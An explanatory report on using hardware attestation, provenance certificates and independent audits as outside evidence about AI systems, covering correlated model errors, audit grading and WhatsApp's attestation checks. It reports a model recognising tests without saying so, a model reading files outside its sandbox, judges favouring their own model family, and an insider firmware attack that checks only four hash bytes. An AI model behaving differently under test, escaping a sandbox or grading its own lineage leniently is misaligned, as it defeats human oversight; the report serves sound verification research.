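# Hardware attestation and certified human-made data as outside evidence about AI systems

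## Outside evidence about AI systems: the basic ideas

Outside evidence about an AI system is evidence whose content does not depend on that system or on models of its lineage. A model's lineage is the models, training data and tools that it descends from or shares with related models. Two sources can supply such evidence. Some computer chips can produce signed reports about the software they have loaded, a procedure called remote attestation. People and organisations that collect data can issue provenance certificates, signed records of where a text, image or label came from and how it changed afterwards. Some certificates state that a person made the data.

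Suppose a developer claims that it trained a model, M, on a dataset, D, of text that people wrote, that M passed a safety test, T, and that M is the model that now answers users' requests. The verifier is the regulator, auditor or customer who checks this claim. The operator is the party that runs the computers, which may be the developer or a cloud company.

### What the claim usually rests on

To check the statement about D, a verifier normally has only the developer's description, and such descriptions are short. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. An outsider cannot tell from this whether the mix includes a particular document or what share of it came from models. Anthropic released the next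 version in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the new system card in a newsletter post, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, and found no meaningful differences in the training summary.

The evidence about T is richer, but much of it comes from the developer or from related models. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house. Many safety tests also rely on the model's own answers, so a model that recognises a test and behaves differently can distort the result. Anthropic's study of the model's internal activity found cases where it recognised a test without mentioning it.

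Related models then interpret those answers. Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.1 ran about 4,100 sessions, each of which probed the new model in a simulated scenario and scored its behaviour. The previous model, Claude Mythos 5, did the scoring and shared the probing with a variant of itself that lacked safeguards. Anthropic also asked Mythos 5 to compare a near-final draft of the alignment assessment with the company's internal discussions. A blind spot common to both generations could therefore go undetected in the probing, the scoring and the review (a correlated failure).

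Anthropic looked for one bias of this kind and found that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. Anthropic had not seen this bias in any model after Claude Opus 4.7, so a model's favour towards its own family can reappear with a new release. Mythos 5.1 did not judge the audit, so the finding does not cast doubt on the audit's scores. Anthropic also reports that external evaluators caught several recent incidents that its internal evaluations missed, including one in which a model read files outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

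M may also differ from the model that users now reach, even if the company is honest. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) states that the company ran all its evaluations on a "near-final release checkpoint" (a checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training). OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.6* warns that the company keeps changing its models, so its figures for models already on the market may differ slightly from those in earlier cards. Anthropic tested final versions unless it noted otherwise, but its service passes some requests to an older model when a safety filter triggers. In one test that hid malicious instructions in coding tasks, the older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 95% of the requests to Fable 5.1 that got a valid response. The share was 10% in a similar test on computer use.

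Outside testers can also lose track of what ran. Gray Swan, a firm that ran some of these tests for Anthropic, found that runs it had labelled "without thinking" in earlier system cards had used the model's extended reasoning, because a default setting had changed. More testing would not settle such questions. Red-team tests, in which people or programs try to provoke bad behaviour, can expose safety problems, but *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) points out that they cannot verify whether the served model is the expected checkpoint.

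### What the two sources can add

Hardware evidence is about what ran. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists some facts that such evidence might establish, including that a specific safety evaluation ran and gave a specific result, that a training run did not use a prohibited dataset, or that total training compute stayed below a threshold. It classes this use of AI chips as still needing research and development. For the example claim, hardware could show that T ran on a particular file of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and that the same file now serves users. It could also tie the training run to a particular data file, but it could not show that people wrote the text in that file, because a chip processes human and machine text in the same way.

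A provenance certificate addresses that gap by recording who made a document, when, and with what tools, as far as its issuer knew. It cannot show that the developer trained M on the certified text, because the developer could have used other data instead. To check the whole statement about D, a verifier needs both kinds of evidence, and both must refer to exactly the same data.

Neither source shows that M is safe or has good aims. A perfect record of the run proves only that M passed T, which may be a poor test. Text written by people can contain errors, malice and bad advice. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) similarly argues that governing AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, requires evidence about what an agent can do as well as proof that it runs on verified hardware.

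### Hashes, signatures and logs

Both sources depend on a few cryptographic tools. A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. The common SHA-256 function produces 256 bits, which fit in 64 characters. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The same input always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share one. A verifier can therefore check whether two enormous files of model weights are identical by comparing their hashes. A near-final checkpoint and the final model have unrelated hashes even if they behave almost identically, so a mismatch shows that something changed but not how much.

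A digital signature ties data to the holder of a private key, who publishes a matching public key. In a toy version of the RSA scheme, the public key is the pair (33, 3) and the private key is 7. To sign a document whose hash is 5, the signer computes 5⁷ = 78,125 and divides by 33. The remainder, 14, is the signature. Anyone can check it with the public key by computing 14³ = 2,744 and dividing by 33, which leaves a remainder of 5, the hash. If someone alters the document so that its hash becomes 6, the check fails. This toy version is easy to break because anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the private key. Real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long. A valid signature shows whose key was used to sign a statement, but the statement may still be false.

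The verifier still has to know whose public key it is using. A certificate is a signed statement that a key belongs to a particular party or device, and certificates can form a chain. A chip maker might use its main key to certify a key for one product line, then use the product-line key to certify the key inside one chip. When that chip signs a report, the verifier checks the signature and then the two certificates. It needs only the maker's main key in advance. That key, together with the circuitry that protects the chip's own secrets, is the root of trust. Anyone who stole the main key could issue convincing certificates for chips that do not exist.

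A commitment is a published hash that fixes data without revealing it. Before training, the developer could publish the hash of D while keeping D confidential. A year later it could show D to an auditor, who would hash the files and compare the result with the published hash. Short or predictable data need an extra step because they can be guessed. If the developer commits to the result of T and the result can only be "pass" or "fail", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. So the developer hashes the word together with a long random number, and reveals both later.

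Commitments are more useful if nobody can replace them unnoticed. A transparency log helps ensure this by keeping a public record that allows additions but no other changes. Web browsers already rely on such logs to expose improperly issued website certificates. A typical log hashes its entries, then hashes those hashes in pairs until only one, the root hash, remains. To prove that an entry is in a log of eight, the log's operator supplies three other hashes, which the verifier uses to recompute the root. A log of about a million entries requires 20. Any change to an old entry changes the root, so a verifier who kept an earlier root can detect it. The operator could still show different roots to different people, so verifiers have to compare the roots they receive. If the developer enters the hash of M's weights on the day of test T, it cannot later substitute another model's hash without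 leaving evidence of the change.

### Trusted execution environments and remote attestation

None of these tools shows what a computer did. An operator can sign the statement "this machine is running M" while the machine runs something cheaper. A trusted execution environment (TEE) addresses this problem. It is a region of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's operator and can report which program it loaded. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of a security guide, the processor usually encrypts data before storing them in memory and decrypts them only when a computation needs them. A hospital could process patient records on a rented machine, and the cloud company's administrators would see only encrypted data in memory. Intel, AMD and Arm each have a version for general-purpose processors.

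Isolation alone does not help a distant customer, who cannot see whether the TEE exists. Bursell (2025), the head of an industry consortium, explained the problem in a talk, *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*. If he does not trust someone to run a program honestly, he has no reason to trust that person's assurance that the program is inside a TEE. Remote attestation replaces that assurance with evidence from the chip. At the program's request, the chip records a hash of the protected memory's contents, called the measurement. The chip signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the chip's maker, producing an attestation report. A checking service, which the customer may run itself, examines the signature and compares the measurement with the expected value.

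The IETF, the Internet's main standards body, defines three roles. The attester is the machine that produces the evidence, the verifier examines it, and the relying party acts on the result. One organisation can be both verifier and relying party. In the example, the verifier would hold the expected hashes of the serving program and of M's weights, and would look for both in the report.

A successful check gives the relying party evidence only that the system "was launched with the approved software state in a genuine TEE", in the wording of *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). How strong that evidence is depends on the design of the TEE, on whether the list of approved measurements is current, and on trust in the chip maker. A measurement taken at launch will not cover any new weights that the approved program fetches after it starts.

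Bursell also described how an operator could link reports. The operator would train the model inside a TEE and obtain a certificate covering the training program and its datasets, then embed that certificate in the system that serves users. That system would also run in a TEE and have its own certificate, so a user could trace an answer back to the training data. His diagram used a single TEE, but large models run across many chips. When an audience member raised this, he replied that standards for extending trust across processors were still under development.

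Signed records can also be made without a TEE. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a prototype platform whose ordinary software observes a training run, hashes its inputs and outputs, and signs the record. To stop users from tampering with the process, the platform runs only pre-approved workflows, which currently cover some simple kinds of model. The verifier has to trust whoever runs the platform, though the paper suggests that a TEE could later reduce the need for that trust. The word "attestation" does not indicate whether a TEE is used, and an attestation may involve no hardware at all. RAND uses the word for technical assurances about properties such as a model's fairness or performance, and cites a software vendor that uses it for documents recording the approved use of models.

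### From trusted computing to AI chips

Remote attestation is older than the AI systems people now want to use it on. From the early 2000s, the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, published specifications for the Trusted Platform Module, a small security component that records hashes of the software a computer loads as it starts. In 2015, Intel began selling processors with Software Guard Extensions, which could isolate and attest a single program. Later designs from Intel and AMD protect a whole virtual machine, the software equivalent of a separate computer.

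The connection to AI governance took shape in April 2020, when *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) argued that ethics principles gave outsiders little means of holding developers to account, and that developers should make verifiable claims instead. Brundage and colleagues defined these as falsifiable statements that evidence and arguments can show to be more or less likely. This definition does not require mathematical proof, and they accepted that some important claims could not be verified at all. They proposed institutional, software and hardware mechanisms, from third-party audits to secure chips. One of their examples is close to the claim about M. A cloud customer might want assurance that an AI service was not saving money by running a less powerful model than advertised.

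The obstacle in 2020 was that trusted execution environments (TEEs) existed on general-purpose processors but not on the specialised accelerators that developers increasingly used to train models. Brundage and colleagues cited an experiment in which a small image-recognition model took 12.9 minutes per pass through its training data inside a processor's TEE and 12.3 minutes outside it, about 5% longer. Its final accuracy was 90.8% inside the TEE and 92.4% outside. Both differences were modest, but the model was tiny by the standards of leading laboratories. The group recommended that industry and academia develop security features for AI accelerators.

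NVIDIA has since done so with the H100, a data-centre chip announced in 2022 that has a TEE on the accelerator itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls it the most relevant current implementation for AI governance. The IETF published its general architecture for remote attestation in January 2023 and a common format for attestation messages in 2025, according to *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026). Researchers have also used TEEs to certify test results. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) cites work on unforgeable "property cards" for a model's performance, fairness and safety scores. These cards need far less computation than zero-knowledge proofs, which prove mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs.

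Commercial services lag behind the chips. Google sells TEE-protected virtual machines and an attestation service, but *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that the interface customers use to query its Gemini models does not offer TEE-protected execution. The paper estimates that companies could adapt existing technology to meet a legal requirement within two to three years. States that make agreements with each other must expect determined cheating, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls for more research, pilot programmes and adversarial testing before governments rely on such methods.

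Hardware attestation and certification of human-made data have different histories. Hardware attestation comes from computer security and chip design, and researchers on AI policy and arms control later adopted it. Methods for certifying the origin of data come from work on authentic photographs and news, the management of paid annotators, and digital identity. These research communities are separate, although they use many of the same hashes, signatures and certificate chains. None of the ten recommendations that Brundage and colleagues made in 2020 concerns proof that people made a dataset.

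## Judging how independent a check is

A second check on a model helps only if it catches faults the first missed. When Anthropic had one Claude model audit the next, the audit could have missed any blind spot they shared. The same problem arose with compilers long before language models.

### A compiler that hides its own flaw

Compilers translate source code, which people can read, into binaries, the files of instructions that processors run. Programmers write the C compiler in C, so they need an existing compiler to translate each new version. Thompson (1984) described how an attacker could exploit this in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

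Thompson altered the compiler to add a secret password whenever it translated the login program of the Unix operating system. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have spotted this change, so he added a second one that made the compiler detect its own source code and insert both changes into the new binary. He could then delete them from the source. Every later compiler would still contain the flaw despite its clean source, because the old binary would put it back. He concluded that no amount of reading source code protects people who rely on untrusted tools, and added that flaws at lower levels, such as a processor's microcode, would be even harder to find.

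*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) describes a way to detect the attack with a second compiler. Call the suspect compiler A, its published source s, and the second compiler T. The verifier first compiles s with T. This produces a new compiler that should behave like A, although its binary will differ because T generates different instructions. The verifier then compiles s again with the new compiler. If s is the source of A, the final binary should match A bit for bit. A never runs during this process, so a hidden flaw in A cannot affect the final binary. A mismatch means either that A contains something its source does not show or that one of the method's assumptions failed, for example because the compiler writes the current time into its output.

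T may have flaws of its own, as long as they do not corrupt s in the same way. Ideally, T is a separate program that no version of A has ever compiled. Using an older version of A as T gives a weaker test, because an attacker may have corrupted an ancestor of both. Even a perfect match shows only that the source and binary correspond, so malicious code written openly in s would pass.

### Separate authors, shared mistakes

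Developing programs separately protects against flaws copied from one to another, but separate authors can still make the same mistake. In N-version programming, a method that dates from 1978, several teams write their own versions of the same program, all the versions run together, and the majority answer wins. The method depends on the teams not making the same mistakes.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a simple anti-missile program from the same specification. Each program had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the failures had been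 independent, this would have happened on about 127 tests, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a Shape of Code blog post on the experiment. Eight programs failed at once on two of the tests.

Some shared faults came from the same gaps in understanding. A program can decide whether three points lie on a line by checking whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the second case. The shared faults involved programs from both universities, so local teaching does not explain them. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one application. They warned that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, but did not reject it.

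In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They gave the original specification to five agent systems running a total of 23 models and asked for versions in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, against about 115 expected. The most common fault again involved geometry. Many programs computed the circle that passes through three points, when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. The fault appeared across companies and languages, although no accepted program from OpenAI's Codex failed.

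Voting still helped, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. The worst group failed on 419 inputs, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. Voting corrected errors that only one program in a group made, but could not correct a fault that most of the group shared.

### Correlated errors among language models

Language models also tend to choose the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average on the 71-model leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On the 349-model leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

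Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same architecture. But more accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Part of this pattern may come from mistakes in the answer key, since accurate models that correctly answer a mislabelled question will all seem to make the same error. Public information about a model's lineage can also be incomplete. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

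These shared errors distort grading. A model that grades other models' answers against its own accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that such judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the judge's own company.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern in law. Models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model answered correctly, but voting gave no way to tell which one.

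### Traits that pass through training data

Models can also pick up another model's traits from seemingly unrelated data, an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, by Cloud and colleagues (2025). They prompted a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They then trained a "student" model on its output, which never mentioned cats. The student still sometimes praised cats when asked for its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B.

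A developer that trains a checking model on M's output therefore cannot rule out inherited traits by searching the data for them. The cause is in dispute. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small set of added weights, so other methods might avoid it. The experiment tested a harmless trait, a fondness for cats, and does not show how often a blind spot about safety would spread this way.

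### The chance that two checkers both miss a fault

Let p be the chance that each of two checkers misses a fault, and let r be the correlation between their misses. Here r runs from 0, when the misses are unrelated, to 1, when they always coincide. Score a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. Each checker's score then has an average of p and a variance of p(1 − p). The covariance of the two scores is the chance that both miss minus p², the chance if they were independent. Correlation is covariance divided by variance, so

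r = (P(both miss) − p²) / (p(1 − p)).

Rearranging gives

P(both miss) = p² + r × p(1 − p).

Suppose p is 0.10 and r is 0.44. The chance that both checkers miss a fault is 0.01 + 0.44 × 0.09 = 0.0496, or about 5%, compared with 1% if they were independent. Of every 1,000 faults, the first checker misses 100. An independent second checker would catch 90 of those, but this one catches about 50.

### How many judges a panel is worth

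The same reasoning extends to a panel. If n judges each have variance p(1 − p) and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their average score is

(p(1 − p) / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r).

For m independent judges it would be p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judges:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. On another task, choosing the better of two answers, the correlation was 0.44 and the panel was worth 1.99. As n grows, m approaches 1/r, so at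 a correlation of 0.391 even a thousand judges of the same kind would be worth fewer than 2.6 independent ones.

The effective number describes how noisy the average is, not how often the majority is right, so Kohli measured accuracy separately. The panel was right on 72.0% of the sentence pairs, and its best member on 71.8%. In a simulation where judges had the same error rates but voted independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those.

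Ambiguous sentences could explain some of the shared errors, but the panel was still worth only 2.67 independent judges on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Human panels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8, which is one reason to use human labels in some tests. The comparison is rough because Kohli sampled from people's pooled answers and did not follow individual annotators.

The results also give reason to doubt that a checker from another company is independent. Pairs of models from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44, barely higher than the average of 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs were all from different families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. Newer models have since replaced these, so a verifier would have to measure the correlation again for the models it uses.

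### Common-cause failure

Engineers who design backup systems call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several components at once. A simple model of this assumes that, with probability γ, a shared cause makes every checker miss a fault. Otherwise each misses it independently with probability q. The chance that k checkers all miss is then

γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ.

As k grows, the second term vanishes and γ remains, so no number of similar checkers can reduce the risk below γ.

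Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, fitted this model to Kohli's result. A panel of nine judges that is worth two independent ones implies a correlation of about 0.44. With p at 0.10, γ is then about 0.046, so a shared cause accounts for 46% of each checker's misses, a share engineers call the beta factor. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 gives an expected range of 0.5% to 5% for electronic systems of diverse design.

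The 0.046 figure is an upper limit. Taiko Toeda, who replicated the calculations, pointed out that the same correlation can arise without any shared cause if some faults are harder to find than others. Under one such model, nine checkers would all miss 0.94% of faults, compared with 4.64% under the common-cause model. Distinguishing the two explanations requires at least three checkers examining the same known faults, because measurements on pairs are consistent with both. Kohli's judges were also rating test answers, so the correlation could differ for a panel that audits AI systems.

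### Grading an audit's independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three questions: who controls the auditor, which components the auditor shares with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence.

| Grade | Control of the auditor | Shared components | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Same model version, tools and hosting | The system's own account |
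| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Different model version, but some shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | An outside firm that the audited organisation pays | Different model family, company and tools; at most a shared cloud | Signed records in a log with outside witnesses |
| 3 | An auditor that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared trained component, a separate route to the data, and disclosed lineage | Records produced inside attested hardware or with verifiable computation |

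The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. If either side does not disclose its lineage, the grade for shared components cannot exceed 1. On this scale, Anthropic's automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.1 would get at most 1 on each question, because the company ran it in-house with the previous model and its own records.

A plain program can reach grade 3 for shared components. A program that compares the hash of M's weights with the expected value contains no trained parts, so it cannot share M's blind spots. It could still share M's route to the data, in which case a faulty connection would give both the same incomplete files. The top grade for evidence also assumes that the hardware's root of trust is sound.

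The overall grade is the lowest of the three rather than their average, in which two high grades could offset a zero. Someone who wants an undeserved good result needs to defeat only one part of the audit. An auditor under the developer's control can approve anything, a checker that shares the system's blind spots misses the same faults, and altered records can be made to support any conclusion.

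Ghanem and Al-Bander tested the rule in a numerical model whose detection rates are calculated from assumed inputs, not measured. The model multiplies the chance that the auditor reports a fault by the chance that a second checker catches it, and gives zero if the records could not show the fault. For an internal team, they assumed a 60% chance of reporting. For a checker from the same model family, they assumed that 90% of its misses have a shared cause, which gives it a 9.9% chance of catching a fault that the audited system missed. Together, these give a detection rate of 5.9%. Other plausible inputs give rates from 2.0% to 15.7%. The rate is zero for two of the four kinds of fault in the model because they assumed that ordinary logs could not reveal those faults.

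Even within this model, the part with the lowest grade is not always the weakest. In an audit with grades 1, 2 and 3, control of the auditor gets the lowest grade, with an assumed 60% chance of reporting. The second checker gets a higher grade but catches only 50.9% of the faults. The three grades are on separate scales, so a 2 on one may not be equivalent to a 2 on another.

Two audits with an overall grade of 1 can also differ greatly in what they detect. An internal team with fully independent tools and attested records (grades 1, 3 and 3) detects at least 51.6% of every kind of fault. A regulator's auditor with equally independent tools but only the provider's logs (3, 3 and 1) detects none of the faults whose detection depends on tamper-proof records. Requiring at least grade 2 on every question would also rule out the internal team, although an audit that exactly meets this requirement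 detects as little as 45.8% of some kinds of fault.

Across all 64 combinations of grades, averaging overstated the modelled protection in 92.2% of cases and the lowest-grade rule in 26.6%. Multiplying the grades overstated it in 15.6%, but understated it more often than the lowest-grade rule did. Ghanem and Al-Bander keep their lowest-grade rule partly because it is easy to read, and they treat their suggested minimum grades as placeholders. They require auditors to publish all three grades. A verifier can use the lowest one as a warning, but should not treat it as a pass mark without better measurements. The weakest-link argument assumes an opponent who chooses where to attack, so it matters less if the main concern is honest error. In the model, a more independent checker can improve average detection even when the worst case stays the same.

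### Integrity and coverage

Evidence has integrity if nobody could have altered it undetected. Its coverage is the part of the system or activity that it describes. A record can have excellent integrity and poor coverage. For example, if M's weights fill 50 files and an attestation report contains the correct hash of only one, the report gives no evidence about the other 49, even if its signature is valid.

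Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an example from Certisyn, a verification company that recorded hashes of the content at 3,413 public web addresses. Certisyn excluded 82 of them because its software might have read only part of the content. For 74 of the 82, the software had stopped reading at exactly its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. The hash of such a reading is correct, and Certisyn could sign it, but it covers only the beginning of the file.

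The scheme therefore requires every important record to declare its coverage separately from the three grades. The declaration must state whether the observation finished, what larger group it came from, and what the auditor left out and why. Without a declaration, the record supports conclusions only about what the auditor observed. If test T has 1,000 questions and the attested run stopped after 600, the result applies to those 600.

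### Verification code written by AI

An ordinary program has no trained parts, but a model may have written it. If the developer asks M to write the program that checks attestation reports, and M misunderstands a rule for these reports, the mistake can enter the program. A list of the program's components will not show where the mistake came from. Ghanem and Al-Bander have hand-written programs in mind when they discuss giving plain programs the top grade. They also warn that whoever writes a verifier and whoever configures the audited system may share a mistaken specification.

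Two recent experiments on AI-written programs suggest that the risk is real, though neither tested attestation verifiers. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) collected solutions to 224 programming problems from twelve models. Majority votes among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. That share fell below 30% when all the programs came from the same model. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or prompt style.

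Routine testing can easily miss a shared flaw, even though an attacker who knows the flaw can trigger it every time. A program that fails on 419 of a million random inputs, as the worst voting group in the coding-agent experiment did, has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests.

People can reduce the risk by writing some tests directly from the specification, including false reports that the program must reject. One report might have a valid signature but the wrong measurement, and another might have a certificate chain that leads to the wrong chip maker. A second program from a different author can also help. If the two programs disagree about a report, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because agents from different companies produced some of the same faults in the coding-agent experiment.

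Even a correct verifier has to be compiled. If AI agents also maintain the compiler, Thompson's problem applies again. Wheeler's method can check whether the compiler's binary matches its source. Wheeler warned that an attacker could add malicious code to one release, then remove it from the source of the next after it has infected the binary. Reviewers who read only the latest source would miss it, so he advised repeating the check for every release.

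## Reading a hardware attestation report

Suppose a rented server answers users' requests, and a verifier wants evidence that it runs the approved serving program with M's weights. The verifier asks the server for an attestation report and compares the report's contents with values from other sources. Each comparison rules out one kind of substitution, so a verifier who skips a comparison can accept a correctly signed report from a server that runs something else.

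### The parties and their documents

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), an IETF document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the attester, verifier and relying party. It uses "evidence" for the attester's signed statements and "attestation result" for the verifier's conclusion.

The verifier needs information from two other parties to judge the evidence. An endorser, normally the chip maker, vouches that its chips measure software correctly and keep their signing keys secret. A reference value provider supplies the measurements that approved software should produce. In the example, AMD or Intel would endorse the processor, and the developer would normally supply the reference values. That makes the developer a source of evidence about its own system again, so the verifier also has to check where the reference values came from.

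Evidence can reach a verifier in two ways. In the passport model, the server sends its evidence to a verifier, receives a signed result and shows that result to each relying party. In the background-check model, the server sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier. The passport model saves work when thousands of users connect to one server, but the signed result describes the server as it was when the verifier checked it.

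WhatsApp's Private Processing service lets users ask a language model to summarise their messages without giving Meta, WhatsApp's owner, access to them. The app on the user's phone is both verifier and relying party. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper updated in October 2026, describes the checks in enough detail to follow them one by one.

### The checks, in order

The phone first sends a nonce, a random number used only once. The server must include this number in the data that the chip signs, so a report with a different nonce may be an old recording. A signed timestamp could serve the same purpose, but Birkholz and colleagues point out that many TEEs have no trustworthy clock.

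The server creates a new pair of keys for the connection and requests a report from the security processor inside its AMD chip. The report contains the versions of the chip's firmware (the low-level software that controls it), settings such as whether the chip allows debugging, and measurements of the software. It also has a small field called report data, which the requesting program can set to any value. Meta's servers put two hashes in this field, one of the new public key and one of a bundle of supporting documents that includes the nonce. Only the TEE that created the keys can decrypt messages encrypted with that public key. Without the key's hash in the report, an operator could show the user a report from a genuine TEE and divert the messages to another machine.

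The phone then checks the signatures. The chip signed the report with its own key, AMD's signing key certifies the chip's key, and AMD's root key certifies the signing key. The app contains a copy of the root key. On Intel's chips, a separate protected program on the same machine signs the report instead, and a chain of certificates links that program's key to Intel (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026, *ENCLAVEX*).

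A genuine chip may still run firmware with a known security hole. AMD therefore derives each chip's signing key from both a secret in the chip and the version numbers of its firmware. After an update the chip has a new key, and AMD's certificate for that key lists the new versions. The phone rejects any version below a minimum and checks whether AMD has revoked the key's certificate.

The last step is to compare the measurements with the reference values. Birkholz and colleagues allow a set or range of acceptable values as well as a single one, so a verifier could accept any of the three latest releases of a serving program. If any check fails, the phone closes the connection without sending a message.

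### What the measurement covers

A measurement is useful only if the verifier knows what went into it. In measured boot, each piece of software hashes the next one before starting it. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a device with three layers. Code in read-only memory hashes and then runs the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system. The bootloader hashes and then runs the kernel, the core of the operating system. A corrupt kernel cannot alter the hash that the bootloader has already recorded. A corrupt bootloader could record a false hash for the kernel, but the bootloader's own hash would not match the expected value. Nothing measures the code in read-only memory, so the verifier has to trust the manufacturer for that layer.

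Confidential virtual machines apply this method to rented servers. A cloud company runs many virtual machines on one physical machine, the host, using a control program called a hypervisor. A confidential virtual machine runs inside a TEE, isolated from the hypervisor, and the processor measures the initial contents of its memory. In Meta's system, this launch measurement covers the firmware, the kernel, the kernel's start-up options and a small initial file system. The initial file system checks the main file system against an expected hash that it contains. Software in the main file system then checks the application.

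Customers can move existing programs into a confidential virtual machine without rewriting them, but the approved software then includes a whole operating system. Schambach and colleagues describe one consequence for the many companies that manage their servers with a system called Kubernetes. Its administrators can run commands inside a confidential virtual machine and read confidential data while the launch measurement stays correct. A verifier therefore needs to know who can log in to the approved software, which the launch measurement alone does not show. EnclaveX, the system Schambach and colleagues built, measures the application separately and releases decryption keys only to that application.

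### From a hash to reviewed source code

A matching measurement shows that the server started a particular image, the file that contains the virtual machine's software. Someone still has to find out what the image does, and source code is much easier to review than a binary. A reproducible build lets reviewers check that the image was built from the source they read. The developer publishes the source with the exact compiler version and settings, and removes anything that would vary between builds, such as the time of day. A reviewer compiles the source, calculates the measurement that a chip would record for the resulting image, and compares it with the one in the report. This check could miss a hidden flaw inserted by a compiler like Thompson's, because every reviewer's copy would contain the same flaw.

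Outsiders could not reproduce the firmware images for WhatsApp's service when the security firm Trail of Bits audited it in early 2025. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta staff compiled some of the start-up firmware by hand and that the build process fetched it from internal storage. It describes how a single engineer could exploit this by substituting firmware that compares only the first four bytes of certain hashes with the approved values, instead of all 32. Four bytes have 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values, so a computer can generate variants of a malicious start-up file until one matches. Normal tests would show no difference, and the altered firmware's measurement would enter the public log as part of a legitimate update. Meta has since automated its builds and now checks that binaries come from recorded sources. The auditors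 list the issue as partly resolved because outsiders still cannot reproduce the images.

A transparency log offers some protection even without a reproducible build. Meta sends the hash of each new image to Cloudflare, an Internet infrastructure company, which logs it and returns a signed receipt. The phone rejects any server that lacks a valid receipt, so even an image built to spy on one user would need a log entry. Meta could still log a malicious image, but the public entry would remain, and researchers could examine the binary for the flaw.

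The protection depends on how strictly the phone checks the receipt. Hess and colleagues found that the app accepted receipts from any of Meta's logs, including test logs that nobody monitored. Receipts also never expired, so an insider could bring back an old image with a known flaw. Meta fixed both problems. Receipts now expire after weeks for virtual machine images and after months for models, and Meta publishes a new list of revoked items every three hours.

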